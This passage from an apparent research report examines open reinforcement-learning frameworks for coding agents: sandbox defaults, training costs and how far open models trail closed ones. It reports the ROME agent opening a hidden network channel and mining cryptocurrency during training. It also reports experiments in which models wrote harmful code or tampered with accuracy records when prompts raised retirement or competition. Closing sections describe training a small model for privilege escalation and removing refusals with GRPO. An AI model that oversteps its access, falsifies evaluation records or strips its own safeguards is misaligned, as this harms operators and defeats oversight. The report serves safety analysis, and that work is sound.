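Some of the damage came from ordinary mistakes. One agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text, including special files that expose the kernel's internal state. Reading one of these files triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. In a security exercise, an agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine but ran them in its own container, which also crashed the kernel. Another agent ran a command that never stops printing, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of its output.

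A safeguard that only looks for malicious behaviour would have missed all three accidents. Running containers inside virtual machines limits the damage from a crash, though other containers that share the kernel still fail. Disk space limits may not help with runaway output if the platform stores it outside the sandbox.

DeepSeek responded with rules that limit which files and communication channels the agent's processes can use, even when the agent has administrator rights inside the sandbox. Together with the network lists, these rules block many routes to leaked answers. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the controls do not generally defend against destructive behaviour, such as triggering kernel bugs.

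### Network violations and mining during ROME's training

The best-known incident happened while Alibaba's team was training its agent model ROME, and it reached the press in March 2026. Early one morning, a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

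According to *Let It Flow*, the team first suspected badly configured network rules or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the traffic coincided with attempts in which the agent called tools and ran code. The model's logs showed the tool calls that had led to the traffic.

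In the most serious case, the agent opened a hidden channel to an outside computer, which could have let someone get around the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. The team also found that processors meant for training were being used to mine cryptocurrency. Neither was requested in a task prompt or needed to complete a task. ROME was not especially capable. It solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, about ten percentage points below the Orchard model described earlier.

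The team then built training data to prevent similar behaviour. They placed hazards in otherwise normal tasks, such as a malicious file in a repository or a bug that the agent might try to fix by changing protected system files. They paired these tasks with examples of safe solutions. Such training can make an agent less likely to attempt harmful actions, but it does not change what the sandbox allows.

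### How well the explanations for ROME hold up

The team calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of an agent using tools under reinforcement learning. An instrumental action serves some further goal, and money or outside access could in principle serve many goals. But mining would not have helped ROME pass a test, so it would not have directly increased ROME's reward.

Training could still have made mining more common by accident, through the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe. But updates would also discourage any mining in failed attempts, so the effect would not be steadily in one direction. The model may also have learned such commands from its initial training text, which no doubt included many system administrators' scripts. An increase in mining from one checkpoint to the next would be evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour, but *Let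 It Flow* gives no counts, so nobody outside the team can check.

Weak isolation explains how the traffic got out, whatever made the agent start it. The account of the incident leaves out which of ROCK's network rules were in force. The firewall traced the traffic to the training servers, and the mining used training processors. This suggests the sandboxes were less well separated from the trainer than DeepSeek's are, although traffic from the sandboxes and the trainer might have left through the same address. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers tightened restrictions on the model afterwards, which also suggests the earlier ones were too loose.

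The team may also have blamed the wrong culprit. An employee could have used the servers to mine, or someone could have planted instructions in a public repository that the agent read. The agent could also have installed a compromised software package, which then started mining and opened the channel by itself. In that case, the log would still show a tool call by the agent just before the suspicious traffic. The task prompts did not mention mining, but that does not rule out any of these explanations.

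The team had the full logs and would probably have noticed an employee's script or an obvious planted instruction. But it has not published the raw logs, and neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded when Axios asked for comment. The agent's commands probably caused the traffic, but there is much less support for the claim that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour.

OpenAI (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, during a model evaluation outside open training frameworks.

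### Harmful code prompted by background information

A controlled experiment can show what a model was told before it wrote harmful code, which the ROME logs do not let outsiders establish. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, trained models on ordinary programming problems and rewarded them only for passing the tests. They also added a system prompt, a piece of standing text that the model sees before each problem. They wrote 108 of these prompts, 36 for each of three levels:

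- Explicit instructions told the model to do something harmful, such as secretly overload the processor.
- Hints suggested a harmful approach without ordering it.
- Background information described a situation, such as a model facing retirement because of its recorded accuracy.

The team tested eight small models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt had its own training run of up to 20 steps, and a run counted as risky if the model wrote harmful code even once. Harmful code included code that changed recorded results, deleted model files, used up memory or sent data to outside addresses.

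| What the prompt contained | Llama-3.1-8B: risky runs | Other seven models: risky runs |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | 100.0% | 20.8% to 91.7% |
| Hints | 85.6% | 5.8% to 49.4% |
| Background information | 74.4% | 3.3% to 29.2% |

The much-quoted 74.4% comes from an outlier; every other model's rate was less than half that. It is also the share of runs that contained any harmful code, so it can be high even if the model rarely writes such code. For example, if a model writes harmful code in one of every 500 attempts, a run of 20 steps with 32 attempts each (640 in total) has a 72% chance of containing at least one harmful attempt (1 − 0.998⁶⁴⁰). A rate of one in 500 is still a problem, because real training runs contain far more than 640 attempts.

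The prompts are quite contrived. In one background-only example, a developer named Danny will remain "a nobody" unless a recorded score reaches 0.9. The prompt gives the exact file where the score is stored and its format, and Danny adds, "It would be nice if someone could help me with it." Another prompt, for a model trained to value collectivism, describes a secret plan against a competitor that shares this value. It names the file and the competitor's website, and includes a suggestion that the model should perhaps do something for the competitor. Calling this background information is a stretch. A normal training run contains nothing like it, and the team expects such behaviour only sporadically under current practice.

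In a second experiment, the model worked as an agent and found the same background information in a file next to the programming problem. Two models that reason before answering wrote harmful code in 3.3% and 5.8% of runs when the information was in the system prompt, and in 84.2% and 69.2% when they found it in the file. The team concludes that agents are more easily influenced by their surroundings. But the file was called "important_msg", and the instructions told the agent not to miss anything important and to consider everything it found, so at least part of the increase probably came from the agent following those instructions.

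This experiment is still the most relevant one for environment authors. Real repositories contain notes, comments and instructions from strangers, and a hostile stranger could write a file much like the one in the test.

Rewards for solving the problem reduced harmful code in one longer run. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B for 60 steps with an explicit instruction to leak data. The share of harmful attempts fell quickly and then stayed low, because the model usually wrote the harmful code in place of a solution and lost the reward. A more capable model might write both. Harmful code became more common when the team added a second reward for following the system prompt, which gave the top score only to code that carried out the hidden instruction.

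Training the models to refuse harmful requests helped some of them but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B. In another test, three copies of that model competed for a place in the next stage of development, and all three tampered with the files that recorded their accuracy. The copy with the highest starting score tampered least. These findings give developers a reason to keep result files out of the agent's reach and to be careful about putting competing agents in a shared sandbox.

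### What existing systems allow by default

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang and colleagues also found that several open repositories for reinforcement learning on code use no sandbox. They report that SandboxFusion, ByteDance's tool for running model-written code, by default allows network access and lets code open local files anywhere by their full path. Users may wrongly believe that the tool blocks this access.

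According to Huang and colleagues, slime, verl and OpenRLHF treat the execution environment as a "black box" that is assumed to be set up correctly. The frameworks' maintainers therefore have no single network setting to change.

ProRL Agent, the NVIDIA rollout service, comes with its own sandboxes but doesn't cut them off from outside networks by default. Its default setup is otherwise safer than usual. Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that Docker, the standard container software, requires privileges nearly equal to full control of the machine. ProRL Agent instead starts containers from an ordinary user account and simulates administrator rights inside them. An agent that escaped would have only that user's permissions, although on a shared cluster these may still cover a lot of valuable files.

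Commercial sandboxes can be open by default too. Novita AI's *Network* documentation page warns that a sandbox allows all outbound traffic unless the user specifies permitted destinations. Vendors have an obvious reason to choose this default, because a new customer's first package download works straight away.

Hawk, a platform for evaluating models rather than training them, has the strictest published default among these systems. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox can initially reach only the cluster's address-lookup service and other parts of the same task. Users have to request internet access. The platform also keeps the keys for paid models out of the sandbox and blocks the addresses where cloud machines get their credentials.

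| System | Outside network access if the user changes nothing |
|---|---|
| slime, verl and OpenRLHF | Depends on the sandbox the user supplies |
| SandboxFusion | Allowed |
| ProRL Agent | Allowed; a flag turns it off |
| Novita AI | Allowed |
| DSec | Only destinations on the task's list |
| Hawk | Blocked |

Hawk's standard setting does not necessarily give each sandbox a separate kernel boundary, so a kernel bug could undo the other protections. Users can choose a stronger boundary, either a microVM or gVisor, a program that handles most of a container's requests so that fewer reach the real kernel. Hawk's "strict" setting turns on one of the two automatically.

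Docker gives similar advice in the documentation for its agent sandboxes. It treats the microVM as the main protection and network rules as an additional layer. It also warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub gives an agent access to everything users have posted there, and that the agent could use the site to send data out.

In strict mode, Hawk reduces this risk with a proxy that allows only read requests to most listed sites. For example, an agent can copy a repository from GitHub but cannot upload changes to it. METR acknowledges that an agent could still leak a small amount of data by hiding it in a web address it requests.

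### A minimum default and what it would cost

A reasonable minimum for any framework that runs an agent's commands would be no outside network access, no credentials in the sandbox, resource limits, logs the agent cannot edit, and alerts that reach a person. Maintainers could put these in their official examples and sandbox adapters.

Cutting off the network would cause the most trouble for users. The repair tasks with ready-made images already have their dependencies installed, so many should work offline. A hub could find out which ones do by applying each reference fix with the network off. Testing all 198,000 software tasks in Prime Intellect's July release would cost about $7,600, assuming ten minutes per task and Orchard's estimated commercial price of 23 cents per sandbox-hour. The hub could then publish a label for each task so that users wouldn't have to repeat the test.

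Tasks that need packages could use a local server with a fixed set of versions. For bug repair, the server should offer only versions that existed before the fix, since agents have found answers in newer releases. The rule should also cover the organisation's internal network, because blocking only the internet would not have stopped the probing at Alibaba.

Users should be able to turn access back on with an explicit setting, which the framework then records with the results. A framework that does not control the sandbox can still test it in seconds. At the start of a run, it could try to contact an outside address from inside one sandbox and warn the user if the connection succeeds. If the framework finds no sandbox, it could refuse to run model-written code until the user confirms that they intend to run without one.

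Keeping credentials out of the sandbox takes little computing power but some engineering. A coding agent inside the sandbox normally needs a key to use its model. The framework can keep the real key outside and give the agent a temporary pass that works only at the framework's own gateway and expires when the attempt ends. Passwords for storing results or downloading private data should stay outside too, with trusted software moving the files in and out.

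Container software already includes standard limits on memory, processor time, disk space and running time. DeepSeek's experience suggests adding a limit on the output that the platform saves. The main drawback is that a low limit can stop legitimate work, such as a large test suite. When an attempt hits a limit because of its own commands, a reward of zero is reasonable. If other work overloaded the machine, the framework should leave the attempt out of training, as it would after a grader failure.

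The platform should write its logs outside the sandbox and also prevent the agent from reading them, because agents at DeepSeek searched logs for answers. The text of the attempts needs little storage, as calculated earlier for Molt, and network records need even less. If each of 512,000 attempts made 100 connections and each record took 100 bytes, a whole run would produce about 5 gigabytes of network records.

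Reviewing alerts takes up people's time, which is a bigger burden than the computing needed to produce them. If one attempt in 1,000 triggered an alert, a run of 512,000 attempts would produce 512 alerts. Most would probably be harmless, such as a failed package download. The software could group repeated events and send immediate notifications only for serious ones, such as an attempt to reach internal machines or cloud credentials. Each alert should identify the sandbox and the attempt that triggered it. Alibaba's team had to work this out by comparing timestamps, after first looking for the cause elsewhere. The framework could also stop the sandbox automatically and keep the attempt out of training until someone reviews it.

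Giving every sandbox its own kernel would be safer still, but it is harder to justify as a universal minimum. An operator who packs machines as tightly as DeepSeek does could need up to four times as many machines after switching from containers to microVMs. The difference would probably be much smaller for a group that reserves 8 gigabytes of memory per sandbox, as in Orchard's cost estimate, because the reservation already leaves room for the overhead. Some rented machines also cannot run virtual machines. Maintainers could reasonably make microVMs the default for security exercises and code from unknown authors, and optional elsewhere.

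## What shared tools make easy to reproduce

A small team can now download a capable model, a framework and a set of tasks, and train its own coding agent within days. In 2024, mostly large companies with private software did this kind of training. Developers' records of several runs show roughly what the training requires and how good the resulting agents are.

### Four documented runs

In July 2025, the Berkeley group behind rLLM and the company Together AI announced DeepSWE, an early demonstration that an open framework could produce a useful bug-repair agent. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks for six days, using 64 H100 processors. The training used reinforcement learning alone, without any expert trajectories, and raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 23% to 42.2%.

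A year later, Prime Intellect used prime-rl to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the Scale-SWE tasks. The run took two days on six machines with H200 processors. The company's chart covers first-attempt scores from 39.8% to 55.4% and ends at 52.2%. Prime Intellect doesn't name the test or give the starting score, but if the run started at the bottom of that range, it gained about 12 points. Z.ai had already trained GLM-4.5-Air to work as an agent, so the run improved an existing skill.

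The Orchard recipe from Peng and colleagues starts with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified. After reinforcement learning, the score was 69.7%. The recipe uses about 2,000 tasks and at most 150 training steps. The score rose to 73.0% when a small second model chose the most promising of several attempts at each task. Their browser agent also needed little data, about 400 recorded trajectories and 2,200 tasks.

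A small team could not easily repeat the whole of Alibaba's ROME project, even though its framework and sandbox manager are public. *Let It Flow* describes more than a million trajectories and three stages of training: further pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning. ROME solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 24.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Alibaba deployed it in its own coding tool, so the framework and sandbox manager are evidently good enough for a commercial model.

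| Run | Starting model | Framework | Tasks or data | Hardware and time | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (2025) | Qwen3-32B | rLLM | About 4,500 tasks | 64 H100s, 6 days | About 23% | 42.2% |
| ROME (2025) | Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model | ROLL, with ROCK for sandboxes | More than 1 million trajectories | – | – | 57.4% |
| Orchard (2026) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Orchard, with slime for imitation | About 2,000 tasks | Up to 150 steps | 61.4% | 69.7% |
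| Prime Intellect (2026) | GLM-4.5-Air | prime-rl | Scale-SWE | 48 H200s, 2 days | – | 52.2%, test not named |

All these scores except Prime Intellect's are on SWE-bench Verified, but the harnesses differ, and a better harness can add several points. A high score on this test does not guarantee success on newer tasks. Peng and colleagues tested an Orchard model that had been trained by imitation but not yet by reinforcement learning, and it solved 22.4% of the Python tasks in SWE-rebench V2. On a 60-task sample of the same collection, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% and GPT-5.2 solved 20.6%.

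### What a two-day run costs

Prime Intellect's run used six machines with eight processors each for 48 hours, or 2,304 processor-hours. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* gives a recent market price of $6.53 an hour for an H200, at which the run would cost $15,045. SpaceX was offering a block of about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at around $5 an hour. That rate would lower the cost to about $11,520, but a small team is unlikely to get the same rate as a tenant renting the whole block.

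Such estimates go out of date quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents had risen 160% since January 2026, so the same run would have cost very roughly $5,800 at the start of the year. The older H100 is much cheaper to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 an hour and an advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74, DeepSWE's 9,216 processor-hours would cost about $25,000.

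The $15,045 covers only the processors for one successful run, not the sandboxes. If the run kept 512 sandboxes going for the full 48 hours, they would add about $5,700 at the commercial price of 23 cents an hour per sandbox. They would add about $540 at Orchard's estimate of 2.2 cents, which assumes the team manages its own cluster on spare cloud capacity.

Failed and exploratory runs can cost far more. Peng and colleagues had run 20 reinforcement-learning experiments by the time they trained their second model to choose among attempts. Twenty runs the size of Prime Intellect's would cost about $300,000. The estimate also leaves out salaries and the original training of GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai paid for.

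Even so, a university group or a start-up can afford $15,000. Xiaomi spent about 170 times as much on reinforcement learning for its larger MiMo model. The $15,000 pays for improving a model that someone else has already made good.

### What spreads with the code

People who download a framework and its recipes also benefit from other teams' failed experiments. Many useful discoveries are small changes that others can copy in minutes, even though they took weeks to find.

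Orchard, for example, avoids groups with no successes or only one, which cause trouble for GRPO. It uses Peng and colleagues' Balanced Adaptive Rollout, in which the model attempts each task 16 times and the software picks eight attempts for training, aiming to include three to five successes. A policy that fixes a certain bug 10% of the time has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and an 81% chance in 16.

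If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the software can train on those four and on four of the failures, giving each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. An ordinary group of eight with the same success rate would have two successes at +1.73 and six failures at −0.58. The drawback is that the model generates twice as many attempts as it learns from. When there are too few successes, the software uses a less balanced group, so it can still train on a group with only one success.

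Settings spread just as easily. Peng and colleagues had the model try each candidate task eight times and kept only the tasks it solved one to four times. They also published the learning rate, the batch size and the maximum attempt length. A new team can start from these values instead of searching for its own.

Some recipes include fixes for unstable training. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt, and a larger teacher model supplies the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student towards the teacher. A common measure of their disagreement is the natural logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the result is 8.5, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Peng and colleagues got steadier training by dividing the student's probability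 by the average of the two models' probabilities instead. For the same token, this gives about 0.69, which is close to the new measure's upper limit.

Teams can also copy ways of getting more from old data. Orchard's imitation data includes 32,536 failed trajectories, most of which other teams would have thrown away. For each one, the teacher model reviews the whole attempt and the test result, then estimates at key steps how likely the agent was to succeed from there. The software fills in estimates for the steps between and trains the student only on stretches where the estimate rises. If an agent found the right file but then broke the code, the student can still learn from how it found the file.

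Another part of the recipe rewards careful work. A judge model scores each attempt on seven criteria, and six of them, which carry 85% of the weight, concern whether the agent checked its own fix. The 69.7% score came from training with this reward. Such a reward is useful for a framework to ship, though the judge is another grader that an agent could learn to fool.

### What stays behind

A framework does not come with the processors needed to run it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A company with more processors can train larger models and run more experiments, including the failed ones that lead to a good recipe.

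Training data spreads much less than code. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, the Meta researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv similarly notes that some laboratories release their training software but few release the data.

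There seem to be enough public tasks for small runs. DeepSWE and Orchard used a few thousand each, and Prime Intellect's collection has about 198,000 in software engineering. Reliable tasks at the right difficulty are harder to find. As models improve, they will solve more of the public tasks on every attempt and learn nothing from them. Companies that can keep making harder private tasks will have an advantage that shared code does not remove.

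Strong base models spread only when their owners publish the weights, and the best ones are too large for most teams. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's configuration for running it uses 64 or more processors. Training it would take considerably more memory, because the training software must also store the information it uses to change the weights. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below.

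### Borrowing between Chinese and American projects

Orchard is an American project that uses many Chinese tools and models. It used slime for imitation learning, started from Alibaba's Qwen models and collected trajectories from Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. Prime Intellect trained a Z.ai model, and its public collection includes tasks from ByteDance and Huawei. Both American projects benefit from DeepSeek's GRPO or the many methods that followed it.

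Qwen is used well beyond these two projects. The ATOM project tracks the use of open models, and its figures, as reported by Technically, show that between late 2023 and March 2026, 70% of developers who made new models from existing ones built on Qwen, while the share using Meta's Llama fell from about 40% to 10%.

Chinese teams borrow from American work too. Alibaba tested ROME on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from a Princeton project, and on Terminal-Bench, which comes from Stanford and the Laude Institute. Huawei's Terminal-Lego tasks follow Terminal-Bench's style. Many Chinese frameworks also rely on vLLM, which began at Berkeley, and on NVIDIA's Megatron.

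Withdrawing one framework would therefore do little to stop the spread in either country, because teams could switch to another or keep using old copies. The same connections could also spread safety measures. A better default in slime would reach American researchers, and one in vLLM would reach Chinese companies.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The time an open-weight model takes to match an earlier closed model is a rough measure of how quickly capabilities spread. Raschka (2026) measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the 29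 days since. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to 16 October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older models and found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the gap had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

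The choice of benchmark matters as well. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates those with public data from those with private data. Mozilla instead used METR's estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
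| Raschka | The same index and date | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | Average for the most capable models | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks; private benchmarks | Leading models | 4 to 6 months; 8 to 10 months |

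Three to seven months is a fair summary of the gap on tests that developers can see, but the true gap may be longer. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, which may be why the gap is larger on private benchmarks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He estimated that it was at least four months behind, and most likely six, whereas Raschka's index gives 95 days. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores with private models before they released anything.

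Measuring the gap between models in months can also miss changes in the gap in ability. If closed models start improving faster, an open model that stays three months behind falls further behind in ability.

### How much frameworks explain

The timing offers little evidence that public frameworks have kept open models this close. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on Raschka's measure when it was released in July 2024, before SkyRL, ROLL, slime or prime-rl existed. On the same measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Epoch AI's general estimate of the gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, even as the frameworks matured.

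Open models were also catching up before the recent frameworks appeared. SemiAnalysis describes repeated cycles in which closed models jump ahead and open ones then catch up. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on the firm's composite measure, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

Frameworks may still matter even though the gap between open and closed models has stayed steady. Closed models have improved quickly, so open developers had to speed up to keep pace, and shared software may have helped them. This software probably helps the leading companies least. Z.ai needed slime to train its GLM models, but it could have used the same code without publishing it. Other people got access to GLM's abilities mainly because Z.ai released the weights.

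#### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a rival explanation. Thezvi believes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on outputs from Claude, but that this is far from a full explanation. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that distillation from closed American models contributed little at most, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, architecture, tools and environments. Big Technology quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball making a similar point. All three are judging without access to Moonshot's training data.

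Peng and colleagues provide better evidence, though on a much smaller model. On-policy distillation alone raised their model from 61.4% to 66.1%. Adding rewards from the tests brought it to 69.3%, about the same as reinforcement learning with balanced groups and no teacher. Distillation and reinforcement learning seem partly interchangeable here, so their separate gains cannot simply be added. The teacher was also an open-weight model, so anyone can compute the probability it assigns to each of the student's tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models usually do not provide these probabilities.

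#### Processors

Companies with less computing power are closer to the leaders in ability than their computing power alone would predict. If a leading company's computing power grows fivefold each year, a rival with a tenth as much is about 17 months behind in computing power, far more than the measured gap in ability. Something else must make up much of the difference, such as more efficient methods, distillation or knowledge from published research.

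This comparison is crude, because spending on computing also covers serving customers and research that never leads to a product. Processors still matter. Thezvi attributes many of Kimi K3's gains to its size, and training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a great deal of computing power.

#### Better algorithms and better base models

Algorithmic progress is harder to separate from frameworks because it spreads partly through them. The Hong Kong team that rebuilt DeepSeek-R1's method within weeks learned it from DeepSeek's paper, but the team used OpenRLHF instead of first writing its own trainer, which probably let it reproduce the method sooner.

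Comparisons between agents with the same base model are more informative. DeepSWE reached 42.2% from Qwen3-32B in 2025. According to Peng and colleagues' comparison table, SWE-Lego later reached 52.6% from the same model, and CoderForge reached 59.4%. Better data and methods added 17 points without a better base model, although the harnesses also differed. Reinforcement-learning frameworks don't explain all of this gain, since SWE-Lego's developers used only supervised fine-tuning.

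Yet Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 61.4% before Peng and colleagues did any reinforcement learning. Switching to the new base model raised the score slightly more than all the published improvements to the old one had. A stronger harness can have a similar effect. Without further training, Orchard's personal assistant solved 59.6% of its test tasks at least once in three attempts with a simple harness and 73.9% with a stronger one.

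Public frameworks are probably a large part of why a small team can repeat a known training method cheaply, but they are a much smaller part of why the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. Those open-weight models come from companies with their own engineers, many processors and private data, and they spread because the companies publish the weights.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

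To measure a framework's value directly, researchers could give several teams the same base model, tasks and budget. Half the teams would use a public framework, and the rest would write their own training code from published papers. The researchers would then compare the teams' final scores and how long each team took to reach them. If ten teams each did one run at Prime Intellect's scale, processor time would cost about $150,000, and salaries would probably cost more.

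Companies could test the role of distillation by reporting what share of their training data came from other models, and by repeating a smaller run without that data. Outsiders can watch companies that lose access to processors or to a closed model's outputs while the public frameworks stay available. If such a company suddenly falls further behind, that would suggest the frameworks were not what kept it close. Several cases would be more convincing than one, because a single delayed release can shift the gap by months.

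If shared training tools matter a lot, open models should catch up fastest on skills with many public tasks and graders, such as bug repair. The longer gap in cybersecurity fits this prediction, since Prime Intellect's collection covers software engineering, terminal work and search but has no separate cybersecurity category. However, open models were also about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly, so they may just be weaker on less common tests.

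Better records would make all these comparisons easier. Maintainers could have a framework save its version, the base model, the task set, the number of processors and the running time with the final weights, since this information is already available to it. Users would still have to add the number of failed runs and any training data from other models.

A template could also test the model before training starts, which would have supplied the missing score for GLM-4.5-Air. At ten minutes per task, the sandboxes for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would cost about $19. Running the model would cost more, but still little compared with two days of training.

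## Misuse and the case for open training code

The software that trains an agent to repair bugs can train it for any task that a program can score, including breaking into a computer. The same software can undo a model's safety training by rewarding answers to requests the model would normally refuse. Researchers have measured both effects, in several cases with the public frameworks described above.

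### Training a harmful skill

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, to gain administrator rights on Linux machines where it already had an ordinary account. Attackers do this after breaking in, and professional testers do it to find weaknesses before attackers do. The grader checks whether the agent has obtained a secret stored in a file that only an administrator can read. The team used prime-rl for the reinforcement learning and Prime Intellect's verifiers library to connect the environments.

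The original model succeeded in 40.8% of 120 test runs within 20 rounds, where a round is one response from the model and the commands in it. After imitating DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger open-weight model, it succeeded in 79.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate to 93.3%. Imitation produced almost three-quarters of the total gain. Training the final model cost an estimated $121, not counting earlier experiments.

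The skill is narrow. The test machines used different passwords, files and programs from the training machines, but most had the same kinds of weakness. The trained model succeeded in every run on 11 scenarios, but in only two of ten runs on the twelfth, which had a kind of weakness the team had left out of training. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, solved that scenario all ten times.

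OpenAI got much less from a more ambitious attempt. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's private training software to train gpt-oss-120b on 264 hacking-competition challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, it failed every attack unless it got hints. Most of its failures came from general mistakes, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent. Reinforcement learning on a dangerous task probably adds most to small models with little such training.

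### Weakening a model's refusals

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used TRL to remove safety training from 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Their method is ordinary GRPO with a judge model that gives higher scores to harmful answers. Training gpt-oss-20b on a single request raised its compliance rate from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request.

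An existing technique called abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly, reached 70% on the same model without reinforcement learning. It also did slightly better than reinforcement learning on three of the four other safety tests. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage across all 15 models. On a score that combines harmful compliance with retained ability, the single-request method averaged 79% and abliteration 69%.

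In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same two processors, using verl's default learning rate. Qwen2.5-7B originally gave unsafe answers to 5.75% of requests in the StrongREJECT test. Reinforcement learning raised this to 78.59%, and the most effective supervised setting raised it to 68.05%. On another test, HarmBench, the figures were 45% for reinforcement learning and 44% for supervised fine-tuning.

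The methods differed more in how they affected the model's other abilities. Its score on school mathematics problems went from 89.4% to 89.2% after reinforcement learning, but fell to 49.4% under that supervised setting. A gentler supervised setting preserved the mathematics score, but the model then gave unsafe answers to only 30% of the StrongREJECT requests. Reinforcement learning also needs only harmful questions, whereas supervised training needs harmful answers too. The run took about 50 minutes and would cost about $11 at the H200 rental price used earlier.

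| Researchers | Model | What the test counts | Before | After reinforcement learning | Alternative without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Runs that gain administrator rights | 40.8% | 93.3%, after imitation first | 79.2%, imitation alone |
| Russinovich and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Harmful requests answered, Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% | 70%, abliteration |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | 5.75% | 78.59% | 68.05%, supervised fine-tuning |

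### What a framework adds to existing tools

An attacker who lost access to every public framework would still have open weights, public data and simpler training methods. According to the marginal-risk argument, a framework should be judged only on how much more an attacker can do with it than with the best remaining alternative.

In the Linux experiment, how much the training helps an attacker depends on which other models the attacker can run. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that supplied the examples for imitation, succeeds in 99.2% of runs without further training, at about half a cent per success, so anyone who can run it has little use for the specialised model. But its weights take up about 160 gigabytes, too much for a consumer graphics card. The best alternative on such a card was Gemma 4 31B, which succeeded in 80.8% of runs. For an attacker with that hardware, the training adds 12.5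 percentage points to the success rate.

The success rate within 20 rounds also doesn't measure speed. Within five rounds, the specialised model succeeded in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, which succeeded in every run when it had more rounds. A faster attack gives a defender less time to react, so an attacker might find the specialised training useful even when a stronger model is available.

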